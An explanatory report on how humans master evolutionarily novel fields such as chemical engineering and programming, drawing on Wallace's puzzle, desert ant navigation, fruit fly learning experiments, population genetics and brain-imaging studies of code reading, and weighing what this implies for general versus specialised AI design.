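# Why people can learn chemical engineering and programming although evolution built no specialist for either

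## The question and the argument built on it

People become expert in chemical engineering and programming, although both fields are far too young for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. How people do this is a question for biology and psychology. It also matters to artificial intelligence (AI), because some writers take the human case as evidence that the way to build competent machines is to make one system that can learn almost anything and then let it specialise.

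Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb inside it for strength. This example comes from *general intelligence*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point with diving in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface, but people have flown faster and gone deeper in metal vehicles they designed. Their distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so they could not pass on inborn knowledge of skyscrapers or moon rockets.

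In this report, a *domain* is a field of tasks that share knowledge and methods, such as chess or chemical engineering. A *general learner* is a system that can learn to be competent in many domains it was not built for. A *specialist* is a system that a designer built, or natural selection shaped, for one domain. An *evolved specialist* is an animal or brain mechanism that natural selection shaped for one recurring problem. *Specialisation* is the learning that makes a general learner competent in one domain. By these definitions, a chemical engineer, however narrow the job, is a general learner who has specialised, and a bee building comb is an evolved specialist.

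Yudkowsky and Soares judge a system's generality by how much it can learn, not by how much it already knows. They compare two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises her routes to the hardware store, the grocery and the office, while Beth studies the map. Alice may well be quicker on her own routes. Beth spends longer planning, but she can drive anywhere, avoid the rush hour and even lay out the streets of another town. Generality in this sense comes in degrees. A mouse can learn a maze, but a human can learn stranger and more complicated things. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, so "more general" is a rough comparison between learners that nobody can yet quantify.

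### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, thought that the theory could not account for the human capacity for mathematics. He raised the problem at the end of an 1869 article and developed it the next year in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*. He reasoned that selection preserves a change only if it helps its bearer at the time. Selection can therefore make an animal only enough better than its rivals to survive, and it cannot prepare an organ for later use.

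Wallace then compared brain sizes on a scale where the great apes scored 10, foraging peoples ("savages", in his word) 26 and Europeans 32. He guessed that a good mathematician outperformed someone whose people counted only to three or five by more than a thousand to one, although their brains might differ in size only by six to five. He argued that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for a forager's life as he pictured it, and that the notions of form and number behind geometry and arithmetic "could have been of no possible use" to early people. He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution, much as a breeder guides the evolution of cattle.

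Darwin had already rejected the shorter version. He wrote to Wallace on 14 April 1869 that he differed "grievously" from him and saw no need for an additional cause in the case of man.

Much of Wallace's case rests on the racial beliefs of his time. He ranked peoples by skull volume and supposed that foragers put little more thought into catching game than a jaguar or a wolf does. In *The Cognitive Niche*, Steven Pinker (2010) responds with an anthropologist's account of how the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people, hunt armadillo. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the cloud of insects at its mouth. They fill it with smoke by burning crust from old termite nests, watch where the smoke comes out to find the other exits, and seal them. On one hunt, after the men had dug several holes and missed the animal, one of them pushed a knotted vine down the tunnel and twirled it so that the others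 could hear where to dig. People who live this way use their large brains heavily, because such hunting requires reasoning about physics, physiology and geometry, some of it improvised on the spot.

Pinker calls the way of life behind this ability the cognitive niche, a term he takes from John Tooby and Irven DeVore. People survive in this niche by working out causes and cooperating. They can devise a new trap in an afternoon, while plants and prey animals can evolve better defences only over generations.

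A narrower puzzle remains, since a talent for calculus would not have helped our ancestors hunt. Pinker answers that people reuse old faculties on new subjects, a process he calls metaphorical abstraction. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, that an inheritance went to Fred and that a light went from green to red. If something has moved to a new place, it is there now and was not there before, and the same inference holds for a change of owner or of a variable's value. People similarly extend reasoning about force to reasoning about causes. Chemistry students extend their intuitive understanding of solid objects to substances made of microscopic objects and connectors. *Homo methodologicus and the origin of science and civilisation* (2023) offers a related account, in which people reuse the abilities behind lunar calendars and stone tools for calculus.

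The evidence for reuse is suggestive. Children make errors they cannot have copied from adults, such as asking for reading "behind" dinner, meaning after it, and in several experiments simple spatial reasoning interfered with people's thoughts about time and possession. These findings support an active link in people's minds between space and more abstract ideas, but they fall far short of showing how anyone learns to design a reactor. Pinker also stresses how poorly the old faculties suit the abstract sciences. People who haven't been taught physics have intuitions closer to the medieval theory of impetus than to Newton's theory, and in most times and places people have counted exactly only up to two. On his account, people can learn the abstract sciences, but not easily.

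### From the puzzle to an argument about AI

Wallace's puzzle contains one question about the past and another about the mind, and the argument about AI adds a third:

- Why did evolution make no specialist for chemical engineering or programming?
- Why can people learn these fields anyway?
- What do the answers show about the best way to build competence?

The absence of evolved specialists has an easy explanation. Nobody's ancestors left more children by designing reactors or debugging software, so selection had nothing to act on. (When selection favours learning over instinct in the first place is a harder matter, for which biologists have models and experiments.)

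Why people can learn chemical engineering and programming is still in dispute. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002), Leda Cosmides and John Tooby distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which solves new ones. They argue that people have both, but that improvisational intelligence is hard to build and hard to evolve. It may have arisen from a growing set of dedicated programs for grammar, navigation, choosing mates and other tasks, within an architecture that regulates how their information mixes.

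The LessWrong entry *general intelligence* puts more weight on what different tasks have in common. Commanding a ship and working a forge, which an ancient Greek would have seen as unrelated skills, may both depend on assembling plans from smaller tactics and on correcting a movement while making it. A brain that got better at those two things would get better at both trades. The entry presents this as a deliberately oversimplified illustration. The two accounts can both be partly true, but an engineer would draw different lessons from them. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, the human example may be a reason to build many specialists and a good way of connecting them.

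The question came up in almost these terms in a 2014 LessWrong exchange. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* casts doubt on the assumption that a good way to reach a goal in some domain is to "construct a general intelligence and let it specialise". A commenter, evidently Wei Dai, since the post credits his "evolutionary comment", replied that the assumption explains how people specialised into "hundreds or thousands of domains like chemical engineering and programming" before evolution could produce specialised intelligence for any of them. He asked what else explains this if the assumption is false.

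Neither side set the reasoning out in full. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. People master domains that no evolved specialist handles.
2. They do it with a shared capacity to learn, followed by specialisation.
3. So one general learner can reach many domains for less than the cost of a specialist for each.
4. So a designer of AI should expect that route to win.

People clearly do master fields such as chemical engineering and programming. It is also reasonable to think they do so with a shared capacity, if that term can cover a bundle of older mechanisms, although some critics doubt that human intelligence is general at all. The poster on LessWrong added that human society took a long time to reach its present power, with each generation building on what earlier ones had learned. A student of chemical engineering starts with that accumulated knowledge, so a fair account of the effort required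 has to include the work of earlier generations.

Step 3 is the weak point in the argument, because the absence of evolved chemical engineers may show only that nothing selected for them. The problem did not exist, so evolution would have produced no specialist in chemical engineering whether such a specialist would have performed excellently with few resources or required far too many. The absence is equally likely in both cases and therefore isn't evidence for either. Where a problem did recur for long enough, selection often built a specialist, and some of those are superb. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that many animals and machines already perform at superhuman levels in narrow domains.

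The LessWrong post also contains a small model in which the general design loses. Each mind has scores from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific ability, and its power is the product of the three, so one very low score greatly reduces its power. If minds scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build, their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. The most lopsided mind wins even though the formula penalises lopsidedness. Combining specialists may not help either. If combining (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) yields only (21, 21, 5), the result has a power of 2,205, less than either had alone. The poster invented these numbers, but they show that the outcome depends on how much effort each design takes, and we have no figure from natural history for the effort of evolving a chemical engineer.

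The human case does support the claim that when new domains appear faster than natural selection can respond, a general learner picks them up before specialists evolve. But an AI company does not face that delay, because it can choose chemical engineering as a target today and build a system for it directly. Step 4 would therefore need its own evidence even if step 3 held.

Being the first to reach a domain also doesn't make humans good at it. The entry *general intelligence* calls humans "terrible programmers", partly because they must adapt brain areas that evolved for seeing and hearing to represent code. It suggests that an AI that could give itself algorithms made for programming might write bug-free code quite easily. Nobody had tested that when the entry appeared, but it is a fair reminder that it's possible to be better at programming than human experts are.

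In AI, the general route begins with *pretraining*, which trains a model broadly on large and varied data. *Fine-tuning* then trains the model further on data or tasks from one domain. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries actions, and the training process adjusts it towards those that score well. The hope is for *transfer*, where learning one thing helps with learning another, though transfer can also do harm. How much data any learner needs depends on its *inductive bias*, the assumptions it makes before seeing data, which make some things easier to learn than others. An alternative is to build many bounded systems. The researcher Eric Drexler uses the term *AI service* for a system that delivers a bounded result for a task with bounded resources and time.

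### What "efficient" can mean

Whether the general route is efficient depends on which resource is scarce. It may be data, measured by how many worked examples the learner needs to become competent. It may also be the time from the start of training to the first useful result, the total computation used in training, or the money the owner spends each time the finished system performs a task.

People do well on some of these counts and badly on others. Large brains consume a great deal of energy and make childbirth dangerous, as Pinker notes, so the capacity to learn has these drawbacks even when no learning follows. Training is also slow, whereas an insect with an inborn skill needs little of it. In data that Pinker cites on hunter-gatherers, men eat more calories than they bring in until age 18, and their output peaks only at 32.

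An AI developer pays for pretraining once and can then copy the trained model into any number of domains, whereas no parent or teacher can copy a trained brain. Whether this costs less than building separate specialists depends on how many domains share the cost of pretraining. A large general model might need only a few hundred examples to learn a new chemistry task and still cost more per answer than a small program that does only that task. The general model would be efficient for a laboratory with little data, but perhaps not for a factory that needs a billion answers.

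## Desert ants, fruit flies and the evolution of built-in skills

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis*, which lives in the salt pans of North Africa, is a well-studied evolved specialist. It searches alone for dead insects and other arthropods on flat ground with almost no landmarks. A search can wind for up to 1,200 metres, according to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, but the ant then carries its find home in a nearly straight line.

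### How a desert ant gets home

The ants use path integration, which means they keep a running total of the directions and distances they have walked. If an ant walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north, it is 5 metres from the nest, and the way home points south-west. More generally, if each stretch *i* has length *dᵢ* and direction *θᵢ*, the ant's position is *x* = Σ *dᵢ* cos *θᵢ* and *y* = Σ *dᵢ* sin *θᵢ*, and the way home is (−*x*, −*y*), which biologists call the home vector. Ants' brains may store the home vector in coordinates of roughly this kind, judging by experiments on cooled ants discussed in *The role of learning-walk related multisensory experience in rewiring visual circuits*.

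To keep the total, an ant needs a compass and a way to measure distance. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) lists light from the sky, the Earth's magnetic field and the wind as sources of direction. The ants measure distance by their strides and by the apparent motion of the ground past their eyes.

Researchers suggested as early as 1904 that ants measure distance by their steps, but nobody tested the idea until 2006, when Matthias Wittlinger and two colleagues trained ants to walk 10 metres from the nest to a feeder along a narrow metal channel. They caught the ants at the feeder, glued pig bristles to the legs of some as stilts, and cut the legs of others down to stumps. They gave each ant some food, put it in a parallel channel and noted where it stopped running straight and began to pace back and forth. Ants pace like this when they reach the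 place where the nest ought to be.

If ants measure distance by steps, an ant should take about as many steps home as it took on the way out, so lengthening its legs before the trip home should make it walk too far. In groups of 25, ants with normal legs began to search for the nest after a median of 10.20 metres, ants on stilts after 15.30 metres and ants on stumps after 5.75 metres. The team then put the altered ants back in the nest. On their next trip, these ants walked both to and from the feeder on their new legs, and they searched at close to the normal distance, 10.55 metres for those on stilts and 10.25 metres for those on stumps.

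The size of the overshoot, about 50 per cent, was harder to explain, because films of other ants showed that stilts lengthened the stride by only about 14 per cent. The team could predict a distance close to the one the ants walked only by assuming that they ran faster than it had measured. A year later, the team published a fuller analysis that adjusted for body size and stride frequency, and its predictions agreed with the distances walked.

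The ants' skill is also rigid. Voegeli and colleagues report that when an experimenter moves an ant from the food site to the nest entrance, the ant runs away from the nest, in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the food. It does this despite the nest's smell, the landmarks around it and the other ants rushing in and out. In another experiment, ants were repeatedly moved from the food to a nearby release point. Even after dozens of trips, no ant learned the direct route from there to the nest.

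This rigidity can be useful. Desert ants find the nest entrance by following a plume of carbon dioxide, but Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026), in *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, found that the home vector suppresses this behaviour until the ant is near home. An ant that followed every plume might walk into a foreign nest.

Selection built in the ant's procedure for adding up a journey, but each ant has to learn particular places. Ants remember the positions of feeding sites for days. Voegeli and colleagues trained 60 ants to visit two feeders in separate channels, then removed the feeders and let each ant search in a new channel that linked the two sites. Forty of them made their first turn on the side of the second feeder, although they had never walked that route. Young ants also have to learn the scenery around the nest, which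 helps to correct errors that build up in the running total.

### When selection favours learning

This division makes sense if built-in and learned responses suit different kinds of problem. The rules for adding directions and distances never change, so an ant gains nothing by learning them. But each colony's nest is in a different place, and food turns up in new places, so an ant can't inherit knowledge of where they are.

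A simple model shows when natural selection favors learning over built-in behavior. Suppose an animal must choose between two actions, only one of which is right in any given case. If the same action is right in a fraction *c* of cases in every generation, an animal that chooses it by instinct succeeds a fraction *c* of the time. An animal that relies on its own experience instead chooses correctly a fraction *r* of the time. Selection favors learning only if *r* exceeds *c* by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of learning.

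If *c* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.8, for example, the built-in response is better even though experience is usually right. An animal that weighed both sources would do no better, because when experience differs from the usual answer, the usual answer is still more likely to be right (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, against 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). If *c* falls to 0.7, experience is more likely to be right in such cases, and the animal should follow it.

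Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, argue that these two quantities interact, so neither alone determines whether learning evolves. The common idea that learning is an adaptation to change is therefore too simple. If the world changes so fast that yesterday's experience is a poor guide to today, *r* falls too, and learning is of little use.

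Aimee Dunlap tested the theory by letting fruit flies evolve in the laboratory. Her thesis, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, describes an experiment that varied how constant the best action was and how reliable experience was. Over 30 generations, the combination determined whether the flies evolved to learn or not to learn.

She and her adviser, David Stephens, also studied what flies find easy to learn. In Dunlap and Stephens (2014), *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, they paired quinine, a bitter chemical, with colours or odours and varied how reliably each served as a warning. After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever cue had been reliable for their population than about the other.

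Biologists call such a bias prepared learning. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* cites the classic case of rats, which readily connect a stomach illness with something they tasted but not with a light or a sound. Rats inherit an inductive bias about where to look for the cause of an illness, not a list of poisons. Selection can therefore specialise learning without replacing it with a fixed response.

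Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, also object to dividing behaviour into learned and innate. They asked how the two interact as flies evolve a preference for one place to lay eggs. Learning might slow genetic change, because an animal that can learn the right choice has less need to inherit it, or speed it up, by helping animals survive long enough for selection to refine their instincts. Both can happen, according to *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, a review of the fly work.

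In an earlier experiment, Mery and Kawecki had shown how quickly a population can become better at learning. They offered flies two foods, one laced with quinine, and later offered the same foods without it. They then bred from eggs laid on the food that had not contained quinine the first time. From about the fifteenth generation, the eight selected populations clearly remembered which food had contained quinine better than the eight control populations did. The selected populations had evolved faster learning and better memory, but were no better at telling the foods apart.

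When food was short, however, larvae from the populations selected for better learning competed less well than control larvae. In other experiments covered by *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, flies selected to tolerate poor food as larvae, or to age more slowly, became worse at learning. The review suggests that such trade-offs may be one reason why flies in nature do not learn as well as their genes would allow.

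These results come from one kind of insect and a few simple choices, so they can't tell us what learning cost our own ancestors. They do show that a capacity to learn has to earn its keep against built-in alternatives. (Dunlap's laboratory kept some of its evolved flies for further tests, but lost them in the pandemic shutdown, as its site Cognition on the Wing explains.)

### Why there was no time to evolve a chemical engineer

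Chemical engineering is only five or six human generations old. A standard calculation from population genetics shows that selection would have had far too little time to build a specialist, even if being good at chemical engineering had brought people more surviving children from the first day.

If a new gene variant gives its carriers an advantage *s*, the ratio of its copies to copies of its rival grows by about a fraction *s* each generation. Each person carries two copies of the gene, so a population of *N* people has 2*N* copies, and a new variant starts as one of them. The ratio therefore starts at about 1 to 2*N*. When the variant has almost replaced its rival, the ratio is about 2*N* to 1, so it has grown by a factor of (2*N*)². At a growth rate of *s*, this takes about (2/*s*) ln(2*N*) generations.

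A new variant with an advantage of 1 per cent (*s* = 0.01) would take 200 × ln(20,000), or about 1,980 generations, to spread through a population of 10,000. At 25 years per generation, that is roughly 50,000 years. An advantage of 10 per cent, which would be enormous, shortens this to 198 generations, or about 5,000 years. Spreading takes longer in a larger population, and among 8 billion people a variant with an advantage of 1 per cent would need about 4,700 generations.

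The calculation also leaves out some obstacles. Most new variants disappear by chance while they are still rare, and even one with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of surviving. An inborn grasp of reactor design would presumably need many variants that worked well together, although they could spread at the same time.

The fruit flies changed within 15 to 40 generations because Mery and Kawecki selected very strongly and started with wild-caught flies that already differed in their genes. The flies could also already learn, so selection only had to improve an existing ability. People too could evolve faster than the calculation suggests if useful variants were already common. But 40 human generations is still a thousand years, and remembering better which food was bitter is a far smaller change than being born knowing a profession.

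A genome can also hold only a limited amount of detail. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a complete wiring list would take about 3.7 million billion bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 billion bits. Even if the genome did nothing else, it would be about 600,000 times too small to hold the list.

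So the genome has to contain compact rules for growing a brain, and experience has to supply much of the rest. Elaborate skills can still be inborn, because many of them follow from compact rules, as the ant's addition of vectors does. Knowledge that doesn't follow from such rules is much harder to build in. A chemical engineer uses thousands of separate facts, such as the boiling points of solvents and the temperatures at which particular catalysts fail, and no short rule generates them all, but a learner can look them up.

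### Many dedicated mechanisms or a general capacity

People need to learn chemical engineering because evolution had too little time, and the genome is too limited, to build it in. These limits don't explain what kind of brain can learn it, and evolutionary psychologists and their critics disagree about that.

Cosmides and Tooby use the desert ant as one of their first examples of what evolved programs can do. Another is the male mouse, which often kills unrelated pups. Mating starts a timer in his brain that counts the days of a typical pregnancy, and he stops killing pups several days before any of his own could be born. Cosmides and Tooby think dedicated intelligence of this kind also guides most human thought and action.

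They argue that a purely general mind would face a "combinatorial explosion" of possible behaviours. If an animal can do 10 things at each of 20 steps, it has 10²⁰ sequences to choose from, almost all of them useless. It also has to know what counts as success. A mind with no built-in concerns would have no reason to prefer looking for food to arranging pebbles. A dedicated program avoids both problems because it responds only to certain cues and selects from only a few actions.

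Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, goes further and argues that any program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. He compares the mind to a collection of "idiot savants" whose abilities work together only if there are rules for which of them to trust. Such rules are hard to design. For example, when Tooby was halfway up a cliff, his terror of falling interfered with his need to climb on to safety.

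Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, find that both sides often confuse the mechanism that processes information with the information itself. A general mechanism can work on very specific information. A chemical engineer may use the same memory and reasoning to recall solvents and to plan a holiday, and still know a great deal about solvents. They think that general mechanisms supplied with specific information might have solved our ancestors' problems, but that evolution would probably have favoured specialised designs that solved them better. They also allow that several related selection pressures could produce a fairly general mechanism, and doubt that anyone can always clearly separate the specific from the general.

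In *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald (2003) accept part of the case for dedicated mechanisms. They agree that humans could not have evolved as nothing but general problem solvers, but they think that evolved motives, such as hunger and the desire for status, can narrow the vast number of possibilities. Hunger gives a child a goal, so the child does not have to consider every possible action, and the end of hunger shows that some action worked. The child is still free to choose how to reach the goal, such as by crying for a parent, copying another child or working out a plan.

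This explains how a general learner can have goals, but it is only a partial answer, because a hungry child still has a huge number of ways to try to get food. Chiappe and MacDonald propose that the child narrows these further by remembering what worked before and by watching other people. Their account fits modern professions rather well. No one has an evolved appetite for distillation, but students may work at it for status or a sense of accomplishment, which are among the motives Chiappe and MacDonald list.

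Chiappe and MacDonald also dispute that selection can respond only to problems that recur. The need to cope with new problems can recur for thousands of generations, even though each problem may occur only once. During the past million years, Europe switched repeatedly and unpredictably between forest and cold steppe, sometimes within decades. They argue that such conditions favoured animals that could improvise, and point out that human brains grew most when the climate swung most. In terms of the model above, *c* was low for many of the problems people faced. But the timing is only a correlation, and it doesn't show which mental mechanisms the larger brains contained.

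Birds provide more direct evidence. A comparison of bird species cited by Chiappe and MacDonald found that groups with relatively large forebrains had more often invented new ways to get food. House sparrows, for example, had opened the doors of a bus station by setting off the automatic sensor. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat on long strings below a perch, and some ravens got it by pulling up a length of string with the beak, holding it with a foot and repeating. Ravens may be born able to pull and to grip, but nothing in their past had required this sequence. Heinrich thought the birds had tried out the actions mentally first, because the solution came suddenly. Not all of them found it, so whatever ability it takes varies among ravens.

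A more recent proposal requires no special human mechanism. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) attribute human abilities to an increase in how much information the brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time. They reject "silver-bullet" theories, which explain human uniqueness by a single adaptation, such as grammar or the ability to read other minds. An adaptation for grammar would not explain mathematics or toolmaking, and the theories can't all be right, because each relies on a different adaptation. Cantlon and Piantadosi also object to explanations that combine many adaptations, because a theory that adds a new one for every human ability can explain anything.

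Their theory predicts that other animals will partly succeed at tasks thought to be uniquely human, and fail as the tasks demand more information. In one study they describe, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-step and two-step solutions to a puzzle box by watching others, but only children of three or four learned the three-step solution. A modest increase in capacity can also make a qualitative difference, because a learner that can keep only two events in mind will never notice a rule that depends on three, however long it practises.

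The theory also has a plausible biological basis. Human brains are larger than those of other primates across most regions of the cortex, and human embryos produce cortical neurons for longer. Cantlon and Piantadosi find no comparable genetic evidence for separate mechanisms of language or mind-reading. However, partial success by other animals is weak evidence against dedicated mechanisms, since chimpanzees could have simpler versions of them. A larger capacity also needs information to process, and the theory allows some inborn structure in each area.

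On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that the brain may be general as a whole even if each of its parts is highly specialised. He compares it to the metabolism of a single-celled organism. Many such organisms make far more enzymes than they need in any one place. Making the surplus takes a lot of resources, but it gives blind evolution many ways to reach a working combination when conditions change. Hanson suggests that the brain similarly contains an extra-large set of mental modules, together with simple ways of searching for useful combinations.

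On this view, people did not need new modules for each new field. Once our ancestors' tools were good enough for them to copy one another reliably, culture could search for useful combinations much faster than genes could. Hanson thinks this explains why people activate less of the brain as they master a task and can often recover a function after brain damage by using other parts of the brain. Other theories of learning could also explain both observations.

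Hanson's account also implies that generality is wasteful for anyone who needs only one skill. He guesses that if engineers could run a copy of a human brain on a computer, they might be able to remove 50 to 90 per cent of it without making it worse at many jobs. Nobody has made such a copy, so the figure is speculative. His broader idea is easier to test, because it predicts that a skill as new as reading code should use brain areas that people already use for something else.

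## What programmers' brains use to read code

Programming is so new a skill that Hanson's prediction could hardly fail for it, so it is more useful to ask which older brain areas programmers use to read code. They might use the language areas, which Cosmides and Tooby would count as an evolved specialist, or areas that help with many kinds of problem. Practice might also make one patch of the brain specialize in reading code, much as it does for print. Only the use of areas that help with many kinds of problem would clearly support the claim that people master new fields with a shared capacity to learn.

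### Two scanning studies from 2020

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, which rises where neurons are active. Since much of the brain is active all the time, researchers compare two tasks that differ in only one respect. Such tasks are hard to design for reading code. Someone reading a program that adds the first three numbers in a list has to see the symbols, work out that the program adds the numbers, and then add them. Adding is not part of reading code, and people who have never programmed can do it.

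Researchers also need to know what an active area normally does. The position of an area varies between people, so its place on a standard brain map is weak evidence of its function. Researchers get better evidence by giving each participant a *localiser*, a short extra task that reliably activates a certain network. They use it to find the network in that person's brain, then measure how strongly the same spots respond to code.

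On the same day in December 2020, the journal *eLife* published two studies that used localisers. In one, *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) scanned 24 adults who knew the programming language Python and 19 who knew ScratchJr, a picture-based language for children aged five to seven. The Python group read short programs and chose the correct output from four options. The ScratchJr group read instructions for a cartoon character and judged whether a video matched them. Both groups also solved the same problems in plain English. The English versions required the same adding or imagining, so any extra brain activity during the code versions should come from reading code.

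In one localiser, participants memorised the positions of eight squares in a grid, or four in an easier version. The areas that were more active for eight squares belong to the *multiple-demand network*, a set of areas in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain. The network becomes more active during many kinds of hard task, including arithmetic, logic and holding things in memory. Researchers link it to attention, planning and control over one's own responses. They have studied the same processes in monkeys, so the network is probably far older than any school subject. The other localiser identified the language areas by comparing brain activity for sentences with activity for lists of pronounceable nonsense words.

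The multiple-demand network responded strongly to code in both Python and ScratchJr, and more strongly than to the same problems in English. Seventeen of the network's 20 areas responded more to Python than to English. Effort alone doesn't easily explain the difference, because participants generally took longer on the English problems. The language areas responded less to code than to English in both experiments, and they responded no more strongly to ScratchJr than to nonsense words.

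Python did produce some activity in the language areas, which Ivanova and colleagues think came mostly from working out the answer. To test whether the English words in programs caused it, they replaced the English names in half the programs with Japanese ones. The response was the same, even in the 18 participants who knew no Japanese.

The researchers also searched the rest of the brain and found no area that responded only to code, apart from visual areas that probably reacted to ScratchJr's colourful icons. Three areas in the multiple-demand network responded more to Python than to the harder memory task. But the gap between their responses to code and to English was no larger than elsewhere in the network, so the stronger response to Python was probably due to the problems themselves rather than to reading code.

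The second study, *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2020), compared code with several other skills. The researchers scanned 15 programmers who averaged almost 11 years' experience. Participants saw a five-line Python function for 24 seconds, then an input, and then judged whether a proposed output was correct. For comparison, they memorised "fake" functions made by scrambling the words and symbols of each line. Participants took longer to answer for the fake functions, so difficulty again does not explain the stronger brain response to real code.

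The same people did four other tasks:

- In the logic task, they judged whether statements such as "If either not Z or not Y then X" and "If not X then both Z and Y" were consistent.
- In the mathematics task, they judged whether an unknown had the same value in two equations.
- In the language task, they judged whether an active and a passive sentence had the same meaning.
- In the control task, they saw three digits, such as 233, and pressed the button for the odd one out while ignoring its position.

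Reading code activated a network of frontal, parietal and temporal areas, mostly on the left side of the brain. This activity overlapped significantly more with the pattern for logic than with the patterns for mathematics, language or the digit task. The overlaps with those three did not differ reliably from one another, and only half of the participants showed more overlap with language than expected by chance.

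Liu and colleagues also tested whether these areas carry information about the code. Half of the real functions contained a *for* loop, which repeats a step for each item in a list, and half contained an *if* statement, which carries out a step only when a condition holds. A computer program learned to tell which kind a person was reading from the pattern of brain activity. It was right 65 to 68 per cent of the time using activity in the frontal, parietal and temporal areas, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It also did slightly better than chance using activity in the visual cortex, at 56 per cent, so the look of the code may have helped a little.

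### How general is the network?

Both teams conclude that reading code relies on a flexible network in the frontal and parietal lobes and hardly uses the language areas. That is surprising, because code has words, grammar and phrases inside other phrases, and people write it partly for other people to read. Liu and colleagues suggest that evolution may have fitted the language areas too closely to natural language. They also suggest that these areas may learn best early in life and be unable to take on a new function by the time most people start to program.

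The teams differ on how general the network is. Ivanova and colleagues describe it as a resource for demanding tasks of any kind. Liu and colleagues argue that code uses only a part of it that also handles logic and other invented systems of symbols, and they found less overlap with simple rule-following. But the digit task used to test rule-following is very easy, with 97 per cent accuracy even in its harder version, so it may engage too little of the network for a fair test. The studies also disagree about whether code activates mainly the left side of the brain. Ivanova and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. In their data, reading code involved both sides, while working out the answer involved the left side more, and the comparison with scrambled code does not separate reading from working out the answer.

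If programming uses the areas for logic, some of what it needs might be in place before anyone takes a course. Marina Bedny's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, where the second study was done, tested this by following beginners. Liu and Bedny (2025) scanned 22 undergraduates before and after their first Python course, which lasted a semester. The students read algorithms in plain English before the course and in Python afterwards. *Learning to program “recycles” preexisting frontoparietal population codes of logical algorithms* reports that activity patterns in the reasoning network already differed between *for* loops and *if* statements at the first scan, and that the patterns for each were consistent across the two scans. In *Researchers watched students’ brains as they learned to program* (2025), an article from Johns Hopkins, OneNeuro Initiative, Bedny says the brain already has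 "the neural foundations for programming" by the time students reach college.

This is better evidence of borrowing than any scan of experts, because the course can't have produced a pattern that existed before it. But it doesn't show that the pattern is inborn. The students had studied mathematics for years at school, and anyone who has followed a recipe has seen instructions like "do this for each egg" or "if the dough is dry, add water". People may find loops and conditions fairly easy because they learned similar things as children.

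A second study from the same laboratory suggests a larger role for the language areas. Liu and Bedny (2025), in *Language as “assistive technology” for programming*, scanned 30 students who had completed a semester of Python. The language areas were only weakly active, as before, but their activity peaked earlier than that of the reasoning network, and its pattern differed between loops and conditions. In two regions associated with language, a classifier trained on brain activity from reading Python could also tell loops from conditions when students read plain English, and vice versa. Liu and Bedny propose that the language areas quickly form a gist of what the code does, which the reasoning network then works through in detail. This is a conference abstract, and the timing is only suggestive, but the results are a reason not to rule out a role for language just because average activity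 in the language areas is low.

The network also seems to differ between better and worse programmers. In *Expert Programmers Have Fine-Tuned Cortical Representations of Source Code*, programmers sorted pieces of code by function while their brains were scanned. The better they were at sorting, the more accurately researchers could identify the type of code from activity in several frontal, parietal and temporal areas. Practice may have made these activity patterns more distinct, or people whose patterns were already more distinct may have become better programmers.

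### Why reading gets its own patch of cortex

Reading is also too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for it. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or 200 generations, and most people's ancestors didn't use it for most of that time. In 1800, 12 per cent of the world's population could read. Yet in people who learn to read, a small area on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere, called the *visual word form area*, comes to respond strongly to written words.

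Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen explain this with the *neuronal recycling hypothesis*, which holds that a cultural skill takes over brain circuits that evolved for something else but already suit the new task. Ventura (2014), in *Let's face it*, lists three features that suit this area to print. It responds more strongly to things at the centre of gaze, where a reader looks at a word. It is part of a visual pathway whose later stages are better at recognising an object despite changes in its appearance, which helps with different sizes and typefaces. It also has more direct connections to the language areas than neighbouring regions do.

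The hypothesis implies that the brain's older structure limits what culture can teach, or at least how easily. For example, a cup is the same cup whichever way its handle points, but a reader has to tell *b* from its mirror image, *d*. Learning to read leads people to distinguish letters and words from their mirror images, according to *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal*, so people learning to read have to overcome an older habit of treating the two as the same.

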